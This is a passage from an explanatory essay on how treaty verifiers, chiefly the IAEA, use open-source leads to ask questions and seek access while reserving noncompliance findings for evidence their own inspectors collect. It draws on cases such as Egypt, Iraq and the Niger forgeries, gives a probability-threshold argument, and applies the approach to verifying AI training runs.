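# Open-Source Information in Treaty Verification: Grounds for Questions or Evidence of Noncompliance

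## Why verifiers separate questions from findings

Treaty verification checks whether states comply with an arms control or non-proliferation agreement. The verifier, the body responsible for checking, uses the states' own reports, what its staff collect on site, and increasingly open-source information. This is information a person can lawfully obtain, such as scientific papers, news, commercial satellite images, company filings and trade data, and the term is unrelated to open-source software. Verifiers commonly let public information prompt a question to a state, or a visit, but want evidence from their own inspectors before anyone declares the state in breach. This working practice has exceptions. It developed for nuclear material, which is hard to get rid of without trace, and how well it would work for an agreement limiting the training of AI systems is an open question.

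A case from Egypt shows the usual course. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use through accounting and inspections known as safeguards. In 2004 its staff followed up on documents published by current and former officials of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority. The documents pointed to nuclear work missing from Egypt's declarations, the reports in which a state lists the activities and sites its safeguards agreement covers. The IAEA raised the matter with Egyptian officials in September 2004 and then carried out several inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's news report *IAEA*. In February 2005 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride (a compound one step short of the feedstock for enrichment), 3 kilograms of uranium metal, and an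 unfinished pilot plant for experiments in separating plutonium, among other things. ElBaradei called this "a matter of concern" but saw no sign of a weapons programme. The IAEA needed the publications only as a reason to ask questions, after which Egypt produced the material and inspectors could examine it.

### The five steps

The Egyptian case went through most of a sequence that recurs, with variations, across verification work.

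1. A lead comes in. A lead is a piece of information that suggests a possible breach and that nobody has yet checked with the state. It may come from open sources or from third-party information, which is what another state, an organisation or a person volunteers to the verifier, intelligence included. At the IAEA technical staff handle leads, with a standing evaluation group for each state. As the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes it, they consider how credible the source is, whether the technical content holds up and whether it matters for safeguards.
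2. The verifier asks. A clarification request is a formal question to the state about an apparent gap or contradiction. The IAEA's stated practice with third-party information is always to approach the state in question first, and in most cases, by its account, the concern ends up resolved.
3. Inspectors get access. Routine inspections cover declared facilities. Complementary access reaches further, but only in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the basic safeguards agreement. Some treaties also let one party demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site on another's territory; the Chemical Weapons Convention is the standard example.
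4. Inspectors collect evidence. Verifier-collected evidence means samples, measurements, records and interviews that the verifier's own staff or equipment obtained. The IAEA doubts this material too: when a sample does not fit a state's declaration, staff look for a wrong label, a laboratory error or cross-contamination as well as following up with the state.
5. A political body makes a finding, a formal decision that the state has broken its obligations. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, set out the chain in the IAEA's Statute. Inspectors determine whether a state is complying, the Director General reports any noncompliance, and the Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to put things right and reports the matter to all members, the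 UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. Only the Security Council can go on to impose sanctions or authorise force.

The tiered approach is the policy of letting open sources justify the question and the access while reserving the finding for verifier-collected evidence. (IAEA documents also use "findings" for the results its own staff reach. Here the word always means the political decision.)

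Some cases stop before the process is complete. The IAEA Board never referred Egypt to the Security Council, and the public record left it unclear whether there had been a finding at all. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009), written by a former head of the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, asks this question about both Egypt and South Korea.

### Iraq in 1991 and the turn to outside information

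In its first decades the IAEA had little use for leads, because inspectors went to the facilities a state had declared and checked that the nuclear material there matched the state's records. Thorne (1992), who served on the inspection team, recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year and that the declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the IAEA had no hard information. In principle it could have demanded a special inspection, outside the routine visits, but Carlson and colleagues point out that it had no specific location to name.

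Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme came to light only after the country lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to open its nuclear sites, and by July the Iraqi government had admitted to three methods of enriching uranium and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Iraq had a full safeguards agreement throughout, but its accounts for declared material could be in order while the undeclared programme ran alongside.

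Safeguards staff describe the change that followed as a move from correctness to completeness. A declaration is correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Bookkeeping can establish correctness, but to establish completeness a verifier has to look for things nobody has told it about. Hans Blix, then Director General, argued that the IAEA could not scour whole countries "in a blind search". Without information on where to look, the right to a special inspection was of little use. The IAEA Bulletin's *Arms Control & Verification* (1997) records that some governments disliked this change because they thought the job was to verify declarations, not to mount "fishing expeditions", and that they were particularly uneasy about information from other states' intelligence systems.

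In 1991 the IAEA set up a unit for open-source analysis in its Department of Safeguards, and its Board heard that staff would draw on public information and on what member states had gathered by national means. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections at undeclared locations. A reform effort called Programme 93+2 began in 1993, and its first measures, in 1995, included environmental sampling and better analysis of information from every source. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to declare far more and to admit inspectors to more places. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2009), in *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA Department*, date the IAEA's comprehensive open-source capability to 1997, so the 1991 unit was presumably a modest start.

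Outside information remains a small share of the total. In 2014 the IAEA was receiving around 700,000 entries a year in states' accounting reports, compared with some 150 reports of refused nuclear trade enquiries. But outside information has more influence than those numbers suggest, and a simple tiered approach doesn't account for that influence. Each year the IAEA weighs all the information it has, including public material, to draw a conclusion about every state under safeguards. Baute's *Introduction to the JNMM Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information*, written from inside the IAEA, calls such sources "undisputable contributors" to those conclusions, especially on completeness. Open sources therefore already help to clear states, but member states disagree about whether they may also help to support a finding of noncompliance.

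### Reasons for keeping the two apart

Verifiers' fear of forgery has a well-known precedent. In early 2003 the IAEA was investigating reports, based on documents supplied by several governments, that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Both countries denied the allegation, and Iraq described a February 1999 trip by one of its officials to Niger and other African countries that might have given rise to the reports. IAEA staff then compared the documents with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, checking form, format, contents and signatures. In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, a statement to the Security Council that March, the IAEA's ElBaradei reported that the documents were "not authentic" and the specific allegations unfounded. These documents came from third parties, but forgers can also plant material in public sources. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation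 and Disinformation*, a paper for an IAEA safeguards symposium, extends the concern to the scientific literature, which analysts might otherwise consider their safest source.

The same documents illustrate a separate problem, custody. When an inspector swipes a wall for uranium particles, the IAEA can know who took the swipe, where, and which laboratory handled it. The Niger papers came with no such record. The CIA memo *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), written days after ElBaradei spoke, states that a foreign government gave the documents to the United States, which passed them on while expressing concern about their veracity. The IAEA was therefore at least two governments removed from whoever produced them.

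Genuine information can mislead too. Satellite images from the same period correctly showed buildings that Iraq had put up or rebuilt since 1998, but inspectors who visited them found no sign of renewed nuclear work. Iraq had also tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, which other governments suspected were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. After going through design papers, purchase records and interviews, the IAEA concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets. In both cases the observation was accurate but the inference from it was faulty, and inspectors needed access to sites, records and people to establish this.

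The governments that supply intelligence also have their own interests, and they choose what to hand over and when. The IAEA reports that some of the intelligence it has received proved accurate and some lacked credibility. Governments' interests can also lead them to withhold information. States that had strong suspicions about Iraq in the 1980s kept them from the IAEA, at a time when Western governments leaned towards Iraq in its war with Iran. A verifier that made findings directly from such material would let its informants decide which states come under suspicion.

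Open sources also reveal more about open states than about secretive ones. Egypt's undeclared work surfaced because people in its nuclear establishment published. A state with censored media and secret laboratories gives analysts much less to read, and what exists may be in a language few of them know. Barletta and colleagues list languages and the limits of ordinary search engines among the standing difficulties. If publications alone could sustain a finding, openness would become a liability, and the states with the most to hide would run the least risk. Using publications only to start an enquiry makes openness less of a liability, but it does not remove the imbalance, since open states will still get more questions.

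The last reason is the state's right to answer, which is a matter of both fairness and good method, because the state often knows something the analyst does not. In the IAEA's *Communication dated 1 February 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005), which the IAEA sent to all its members at Egypt's request, Egypt argued that it and the IAEA had "differing interpretations" of its obligations. States also need a chance to answer evidence that verifiers collect themselves. In 2007 and 2008, samples from the Egyptian site at Inshas contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which Egypt suggested had come in on contaminated transport containers. The IAEA had not identified the source when it next reported to its Board, so even evidence with an impeccable chain of custody settled very little by itself.

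### The violator controls the site

One large objection to this separation is that a state in violation usually controls the site where the evidence is. If only inspectors' evidence counts, the state has a strong reason to clean up the site before they arrive.

Iraq hid evidence of its nuclear work from inspectors in 1991. When inspectors reached Tuwaitha that May, they found buildings stripped of equipment and records burned. Some buildings showed signs of further wrecking after the bombing had stopped, with debris brought from elsewhere to cover traces of earlier work. Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near the site. A second team followed the discs to a military camp, but the authorities kept it out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. When the equipment turned up at another camp, the inspectors arrived without warning.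 While their colleagues argued at the gate, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two more drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with what turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium.

In the end, the inspectors collected the evidence themselves, which in a sense vindicates the practice. But they had rights of access that no ordinary safeguards agreement provides, intelligence photographs to guide them, and the threat of tougher sanctions behind them. They were also lucky. Iraq tried to blow up some of the magnets and failed because the metal was too thick. Another site, Tarmiya, had a huge electrical supply that did not fit its stated purpose of making transformers, and cleaning up the site could not hide it. If the equipment had been smaller or more fragile, the three-day delay at the gate might have given Iraq enough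 time to get rid of the evidence.

Waiting for inspectors' evidence can also let a case fade out over time without anyone deciding it. In its report to the Board on safeguards in 2008, the IAEA called the issues from Egypt's 2005 case "no longer outstanding", although more undeclared material had come to light since. In *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, Goldschmidt (2009) complained that the Board should have heard about that material, and about the enriched particles, much sooner. Goldschmidt saw no ground for concluding that Egypt had set out to conceal anything, but objected that the secretariat seemed reluctant to report what it had found.

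### The same steps for an AI training run

Suppose a group of states agreed to declare every AI training run above a compute threshold. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. Developers carry out the largest runs in data centres on thousands of AI chips, processors that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the threshold would be set in the same unit. The run produces model weights, which are numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds to an input. Weights are a computer file, so anyone who has them can copy them. A developer may also keep a training record: the data, settings, logs and saved intermediate copies that someone could later use to check the run.

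Such a duty would immediately face the completeness problem, because the verifier would have to notice runs that nobody declared, which is harder than checking a declared run against its training record. A research paper, a large purchase of chips or a satellite image of a new power line to a data centre could provide a lead, and the verifier could then write to the government concerned or visit the building. The fourth step looks weaker, because the chips can be used for other work as soon as the run is over, and most of what the run leaves behind is data that its owner can delete.

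## Screening a lead and deciding whether to ask

A verifier must decide whether a lead, such as a research paper or a satellite image, justifies writing to a government. The IAEA described how its staff decide this in its 2014 report to the Board on state-level safeguards (GOV/2014/41). Most of the procedure is careful common sense, but it gives no figure for how strong a lead must be. The second half of this section explains what such a figure would depend on.

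### The IAEA's procedure

The IAEA sorts information into three classes: what the state supplies, what the IAEA's own work produces, and what comes from open sources and third parties. Staff compare sources to look for discrepancies. For example, they compare the depleted uranium a state reports with the IAEA's directory of radiotherapy centres, because some radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding.

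The third class has grown quickly. In 2014 the IAEA had contracts with about 20 commercial suppliers of satellite images. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,768 images were acquired in 2023, up from 556 in 2017.

Staff check such material in three ways, which the IAEA illustrates with a scientific article on conversion, the chemistry that turns uranium from one compound into another as a step towards enrichment or making fuel. They first assess the source's credibility, and a reputable journal counts in the article's favour. Specialists then check the technical content for flaws, because a description of chemistry that could not have worked is poor evidence that anyone did it. Finally, staff ask whether the work is relevant to safeguards. Experiments with nuclear material are relevant because the state has to account for that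 material. In a state with an Additional Protocol, some research without nuclear material is also relevant because, as Barletta and colleagues note, the state's declarations cover fuel-cycle research of that kind too.

If the article passes all three checks, staff compare it with what the state has told them. If the state has already declared the laboratory and its uranium, there is nothing to ask. If it hasn't, the IAEA can send a letter requesting clarification, or it can send inspectors, within legal limits that the next section covers. If an article turns out to have no bearing on safeguards, staff stop evaluating it and don't follow up. The IAEA chooses follow-up based on its potential value for detecting undeclared material, so a weak lead about something serious might prompt a letter when a solid lead about something trivial would not.

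Third-party information goes through the same assessment. The IAEA says that some of it proved not credible after "evaluation and verification activities", so desk review alone presumably did not weed out all the unreliable information. The checks can be simple. Parada and colleagues quote ElBaradei's recollection that "google searches and common sense" were sometimes enough. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, a current summary of its practice, staff also use other information they hold to corroborate whatever passes validation.

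### Testing a lead against other evidence

A waste store in Iran shows what corroboration involves. In October 2014 Iranian media reported that the head of the country's atomic energy organisation had visited a nuclear waste facility under construction in Isfahan province. *Open Source Analysis in support to the identification of possible undeclared nuclear activities* (Pabian, Renda and Cojazzi, 2018) describes the search that followed. In early 2015, commercial satellite images revealed a likely site near the town of Anarak. A facility nearing completion in 2014 should have left earlier traces, and an image from October 2011 did show building work under way. Geological studies described dry, stable ground, suitable for storing waste. In April 2016 Iran opened the facility and released videos that matched the site. The people who produced the news report, the images and the geological studies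 had no need to know of one another's work.

The same images unexpectedly showed a small new ore-processing plant next to the old Meskani mine, which had long been thought abandoned. The ore in the area contained both copper and uranium, so Pabian and colleagues considered whether each piece of evidence favoured a copper mill or a uranium mill. The plant looked strikingly like Iran's known uranium mill at Ardakan, but copper and uranium mills share most of their equipment, so the resemblance was weaker evidence than it seemed. A hall where an electric current draws copper out of solution would have shown that the plant processed copper, but it could not be reliably identified in the images. Some studies put the uranium concentration at about 10 parts per million, a hundredth of what a commercial mine needs, but another source reported that the mine held up to 200 tonnes of uranium.

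The operating company had a website describing a copper business, with photographs and an equipment list. The site supported an innocent explanation, but a company could put one up as a cover story, which Pabian and colleagues list as a method of concealment. They concluded that the available information indicated the plant only refined copper. They also called it a strong candidate for complementary access, because it was not declared to the IAEA and stood right beside a facility that was. A visit could make sense even though the plant probably had no nuclear purpose.

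Trade records are another way to test a lead, and the suspected state has less control over them. If some of a plant's equipment came from abroad, the exporting country may have a record of the sale. The IAEA already relies on other states' export reports for countries that have little nuclear activity and so report little themselves. But a careful buyer spreads purchases over several suppliers or mixes them with legitimate orders, so trade records that show nothing suspicious don't rule out a violation.

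### Ten articles, one source

A second source corroborates the first only if it could have been right when the first was wrong. In 2011 a Georgetown University group under Phillip Karber suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most estimates were no higher than a couple of hundred. The press reported the claim, and the Federation of American Scientists' *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (2011) collects some of the headlines, including one about warheads in "secret tunnels".

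The high figure seemed to rest on several Chinese sources. Kulacki (2011), in *The Sources of Karber's Sources*, describes a search for their origin that reached Hong Kong and the Caltech library. The sources were blog posts whose writers had only asked about numbers they had seen online. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Research in the Internet Age*, the numbers came from a short essay that a graduate student in Singapore published in 1996, which used an anonymous 1995 post on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog by nuclear specialists, criticized Karber's research for stopping at the blog posts, which it said any responsible scholar would have traced back.

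The blog posts add no evidence to the Usenet post because the bloggers relied on it alone and would have written the same thing whether or not China had the warheads. Ten articles that repeat one source therefore count as one piece of evidence.

A verifier for AI training would face the same problem. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told the broadcaster CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s". DeepSeek is a Chinese AI developer, and the H100 is an Nvidia chip that American export controls kept from China. Fortune (2025) reported the remark as a claim by a sceptic. TweakTown's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs says CEO* attributed it to DeepSeek's own chief executive, which made a competitor's hearsay look like an admission. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" on social media, which a hasty reader might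 have taken as independent confirmation, but Sherwood News judged that most such suspicions were speculation.

Then TechSpot covered a new report that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 "Hopper" chips. Nvidia's Hopper generation includes the H100, but also the H800, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023. The later claim could therefore be true even if no chips were smuggled, so the matching number doesn't confirm the earlier claim.

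### Planted and machine-made leads

Repeated reports are more misleading when someone has coordinated them. On 25 June 2025, a website called CourrierFrance24 published a story claiming that the French state nuclear company Orano was shipping depleted uranium to a national park in Armenia. DFRLab's *How a forged France 24 report fueled a radioactive lie* (2025) traces how the story spread. Someone had registered the site nine days earlier to imitate the broadcaster France 24, used real journalists' names and photographs, and listed a company number that does not appear in the French register. A second site, posing as a real Armenian environmental group, condemned the shipments and cited CourrierFrance24. Posts on X then named the environmental group as the original source. Azerbaijan's state news agency ran the story in three languages, and the Armenian outlet MediaMax published it by mistake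 and later apologised.

An analyst going by the number of outlets would have counted a broadcaster, an environmental group, a news agency and an Armenian newsroom as four sources, but all four traced back to one invented article. DFRLab found 645 posts on X that pushed the claim in its first days, and only 25 were original.

A forged Pakistani government memo from May 2025, supposedly confirming a radiation leak in the north of the country, was much cruder. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, pointed to its inconsistencies and spelling mistakes, and Soch Fact Check found that it named a hospital that does not exist. The IAEA told *The Indian Express* that, based on the information it had, no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked. Analysts cannot count on such clues for much longer, because forgers can use language models to avoid spelling mistakes.

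Satellite images are becoming easier to fake. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, the state-linked *Tehran Times* posted "before" and "after" satellite pictures of an American radar supposedly destroyed in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) matched the first picture to a Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025, with every vehicle in the same place. The second was an AI-generated alteration, and an AFP report in Dawn noted that it also showed the parked cars in the same positions. The checkers needed a dated original for comparison, and these were becoming scarcer because many satellite companies had restricted access to their sharpest wartime images. Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine images showed the damage, so the event in the forgery had partly happened.

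Parada and colleagues warn that a state could forge satellite images to implicate a rival or to hide its own work. A verifier that buys images directly from the satellite operator is less exposed to forgeries than one that finds them on social media, because it at least knows who took them. Text is harder to protect this way. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which summarizes a workshop with 30 outside specialists, states that generative AI "enables disinformation at an unprecedented scale".

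Fakes can also discredit true reports. Iran's embassy in Austria illustrated the bombing of a girls' school in Minab with an AI-generated picture of a child's bloodied backpack. The bombing was real, and a researcher told PolitiFact that exposing the fake had given "ammunition" to people who denied that it happened. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, found that people had dismissed authentic photographs as fake during the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran. Analysts who expose a forgery should drop it from the file and return to their earlier assessment, which may still be that something happened.

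### Why a question needs less proof than a finding

The weight of a lead can be put in numbers. Express the chance of a breach as odds, the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't. When a lead arrives,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the state is in breach before the lead is considered, and the posterior odds are the odds after it is considered. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing such a lead if the state is in breach, divided by the probability of seeing it if the state is not.

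If the prior probability of a breach is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and a lead is ten times more likely when there is a breach than when there is not, the posterior odds are 10 to 99. That is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 cases, 10 involve a breach and 990 do not. If half of the breaches and one in twenty of the innocent cases produce such a lead, the verifier receives 5 true leads and about 50 false ones. The probability of a breach is much lower than "ten times more likely" suggests because innocent cases are so numerous that even a low rate of false leads produces far more false leads than true ones.

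Nobody should condemn a state on a probability of 9%. Whether 9% is enough to ask depends on what the two possible errors cost. Let F be the cost of taking a step against a state that has complied, M the cost of failing to take it against a state in breach, and p the probability of a breach. Taking the step has an expected error cost of (1 − p)F, and holding back has one of pM. The step is worth taking when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

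p > F / (F + M)

For a letter, F is some staff time and some irritation in a foreign ministry. M is less than the full damage of a hidden programme, because the letter might not have uncovered it, but it is still much larger than F. If M is 50 times F, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The lead, at 9%, is well above that. The prior of 1% is below it, so the verifier has no reason to write to states it has heard nothing about.

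For a finding, by contrast, acting wrongly does more harm than holding off. A wrongful finding can bring sanctions on an innocent country and would hurt the verifier's credibility in every later case, whereas a verifier that holds off can usually go on inspecting. If a wrongful finding is 20 times as harmful as wrongly holding off, the threshold probability of a violation is 20/21, or about 95%. Starting from a probability of 1%, a likelihood ratio of 2 is about enough to justify the letter, while a finding needs a ratio of nearly 2,000.

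The multiples of 50 and 20 are invented, and a government that fears a neighbour's weapons programme would choose others. But the gap would remain under many other choices. Even if a wrongful finding were only as bad as a missed violation, the threshold would be 50%, and the lead would still fall well short.

Under the formula, a second lead that is as strong as the first and independent of it multiplies the odds by ten again, bringing the probability to about 50%. A copied article leaves the odds unchanged. An analyst who mistook ten copies for ten independent leads would multiply the odds by ten billion and feel certain because of a single anonymous post. Forgery lowers the ratio because it makes leads against innocent states more common. If fabricated stories made those leads four times as common and changed nothing else, the ratio would fall from 10 to 2.5 and the probability after one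 lead to about 2.5%, barely enough to justify a letter.

In practice nobody knows these ratios. Pabian and colleagues note that for many methods no reliable study shows how often they would detect a sign of nuclear work that was really there. So the 10 in the example would be an analyst's judgement, and a colleague might say 3. Writing the numbers down at least shows whether the two disagree about the lead, the state, or how serious a mistake would be. Analysts can update the odds in the same way using what inspectors later find.

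### Asking too often and too rarely

Even with a threshold of 2%, there are reasons not to ask about everything. Barletta and colleagues reported in 2009 that search procedures filtered thousands of items, and that analysts then reviewed hundreds every day and also had to prepare more than 100 state evaluations a year. If they reviewed 300 items each working day and one in a hundred led to a letter, about 750 letters would go out each year. If each lead had a 9% chance of being right, about 680 of those letters would go to states that had done nothing wrong, and staff would have to read and check every reply.

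A letter also does more harm when many have already been sent. A ministry that has answered nineteen pointless questions will take the twentieth less seriously, and governments that already suspected the IAEA of asking questions without specific grounds would see their suspicion confirmed. Hostile outsiders can deliberately increase the number of letters by spreading false stories, which take an afternoon to plant and may take the verifier weeks to check. The IAEA's 2025 workshop summary reports that AI already helps staff choose which open-source items to read first, though it rules out letting AI recommend safeguards conclusions. Better sorting saves reading time, but it doesn't make a government that has received too many letters more willing to answer the next one.

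The opposite failure, not asking about a real breach, is harder to notice because it leaves no record. The Arms Control Association reports that Egypt, for example, ran 16 experiments between 1990 and 2003 irradiating small amounts of natural uranium in two research reactors that were under safeguards the whole time. The experiments had ended by the time the IAEA asked about the officials' publications in 2004. An earlier question might have stopped them sooner. Verifiers that insist on near-certainty before asking will mostly learn about work that has already finished.

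The harm from asking late depends on how long the evidence lasts. Uranium particles can stay on a laboratory wall for years, which gives the IAEA time to look for a second source, but the logs of an AI training run can disappear in an afternoon. Because a verifier of such runs may lose the evidence by waiting, a weaker lead is enough to justify a letter, although the letter also warns a guilty developer that somebody has noticed.

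## Asking the state and gaining access

A verifier following up a lead can use only the rights that states have given it. The IAEA can write to a government on its own initiative and, within limits, send inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state has to start the process, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no verifier. The rules differ on what may prompt a visit, how fast a state must respond and who can stop an inspection. These differences matter for open-source leads because an article or a satellite image is often the only information available at this stage.

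### The IAEA's rights

Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that requires it to clarify any report it has submitted if the IAEA asks. The Additional Protocol extends this duty to a much wider declaration, covering research, manufacturing and the buildings around nuclear facilities. Under the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), states should reply within 30 days. The duty covers only information the state has already provided, so IAEA staff have to turn a lead into a question about a report or a declaration. If a journal article describes uranium experiments at an undeclared laboratory, they can ask why the laboratory is missing. When an exporting country reports a sale of listed nuclear equipment, the IAEA can also ask the importing state to confirm it within 60 days.

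Article 4.d of the Additional Protocol is the rule closest to the tiered approach. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the model text. When a question or inconsistency arises, the IAEA must give the state an opportunity to clarify it, and must do so before requesting access unless it considers that the delay "would prejudice the purpose for which the access is sought". In either case, the IAEA may not draw any conclusion until the state has had that opportunity.

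Inspectors can therefore visit a site before the state has explained itself, for instance when someone might scrub a workshop floor to remove evidence. They can't draw conclusions from what they find until the state has had a chance to respond. The IAEA itself judges whether delay would do harm, and the article sets no minimum standard of evidence for raising a question, so a newspaper story could be enough.

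Inspectors' right of access depends on the type of location. They can selectively visit any part of a declared nuclear site without having a question to resolve. They need a question or an inconsistency to resolve before visiting places where the state has declared only research without nuclear material, or the manufacture of certain equipment. They also need one to visit a location that appears in no declaration, and there they may at first only take environmental samples, such as wall swipes. If the samples don't settle the matter, they may look around and use radiation detectors.

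A state that is "unable" to give access to one of these research, manufacturing or undeclared locations must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in some other way. For an undeclared location, it can offer access to a neighbouring one. The IAEA's right of access is therefore weakest at the kinds of places that open-source leads tend to concern.

The IAEA must normally give 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and the activities it plans. If inspectors are already visiting a site for another purpose, it can give two hours' notice to enter another building there, or less in exceptional circumstances. State officials may accompany the inspectors but not delay them. The state can also ask for managed access, such as a route through the building that protects commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. It must issue inspectors multiple-entry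 visas valid for at least a year, which makes it harder to delay access by withholding visas. The IAEA must tell the state what it did within 60 days of the visit and share any results within 30 days of establishing them.

In a state without an Additional Protocol, routine inspectors see only the records and agreed points in declared facilities. To go further against the state's wishes, the IAEA needs a special inspection. It can seek one when the information the state has provided, including its explanations, is not enough for the IAEA to do its job. The two sides must consult at once, and any extra access requires the state's agreement. If they disagree, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration, but the Board can also decide that action is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to act before the dispute ends. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive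 Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) describes the special inspection as the next resort also when a state with a protocol refuses access.

Special inspections "have not often been carried out", according to IAEA guidance. Demanding one implies that a government's explanations have failed, and can turn a technical query into a diplomatic crisis. The IAEA often prefers to request a voluntary visit, which it calls a transparency measure, but the state can refuse.

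### Chemical weapons, nuclear tests and biological weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, states should "whenever possible" try to clear up doubts among themselves first. A state questioned by another must answer within 10 days. The asking state can also go through the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, which forwards the request within 24 hours. The answer is again due within 10 days. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the asking state can request a special session of all the convention's members.

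None of this is required before a challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any location in another member's territory, and must supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern. The text excludes no type of source, so press reports and commercial images are admissible. The Council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention.

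The inspected state still gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the perimeter. That adds up to five days. To compensate for the delay, the Convention requires the state to start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival, and lets inspectors watch the exits once they get there. By 2022, when the Convention had been in force for 25 years, no state had requested a challenge inspection. Governments presumably feared that a search that found nothing would embarrass them and invite a retaliatory request.

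The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) is not in force, but the organisation preparing for it already runs a worldwide network of seismic, sound and radioactivity sensors. The treaty also encourages states to seek clarification first, with a much shorter deadline of 48 hours. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) points out that this procedure has received far less attention than the sensors and the inspection exercises.

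Under the treaty, a request for an on-site inspection must be based on data from the international sensor network, technical information from "national technical means", or both. These means are a state's own monitoring systems, such as satellites and seismometers, and the state must have used them consistently with international law. The treaty doesn't list them among its verification measures, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* explains that states can still use them. Open-source information alone is not enough, so a newspaper report of a test could justify a question but not an inspection. Since the treaty doesn't define national technical means, a government could probably include a purchased satellite image in its own technical analysis, though other governments might object.

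Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it, whereas the test-ban treaty requires approval from at least 30 of its Executive Council's 51 members. This means 22 members can prevent an inspection by opposing it or abstaining. The Council must decide within 96 hours of the request, and the suspected state has 72 hours to offer an explanation. Inspectors must reach the country within six days.

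Speed matters because xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can leak from an underground explosion, has a half-life of a little over five days. About 45% of it remains after six days, and about 2% after the 30 days the IAEA allows for a clarification. The IAEA can usually wait that long because the uranium particles it looks for last for years.

The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody a standing right to inspect a suspected laboratory. Under Article V, states undertake to consult one another about any problem, and a review conference in 1991 agreed that any state could call a formal consultative meeting, to be held within 60 days. Under Article VI, a state that finds another in breach can complain to the UN Security Council, and the complaint should include "all possible evidence". The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but this power doesn't cover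 a suspected programme when no use is alleged.

| Route | Admissible trigger | Deadline | Who approves | What refusal means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA question and complementary access | A gap or inconsistency in a declaration, from any source; none needed for declared nuclear sites | 30 days to answer; normally 24 hours' notice of a visit | IAEA staff decide | The state may offer alternatives at some locations; the IAEA can seek a special inspection or go to the Board |
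| IAEA special inspection | Inadequate information from the state, including its explanations | Consultation at once; no fixed date for entry | The state agrees, or the Board demands urgent action | The Board can report the state to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any appropriate information, which the requesting state must supply | 10 days to answer; up to 108 hours from arrival to entry | Automatic unless 31 of 41 Council members object within 12 hours | The state has no right to refuse; members decide on measures |
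| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | For questions, any concern; for inspections, sensor network data or national technical means | 48 hours to answer; inspectors arrive within 6 days | 30 of 51 Council members | The state may not refuse an approved inspection; members can go to the UN |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Any problem a state raises | Formal meeting within 60 days | Nobody can order an inspection | The accuser can complain to the Security Council |

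### Egypt, 2004 to 2005

The IAEA had an open question about Egypt before the publications came up. In 2001 it asked about traces of nuclear material in samples from the country's hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. According to the Arms Control Association, Egypt replied in 2003 that the particles came from contaminated reactor water. The IAEA was still analysing that explanation in February 2005.

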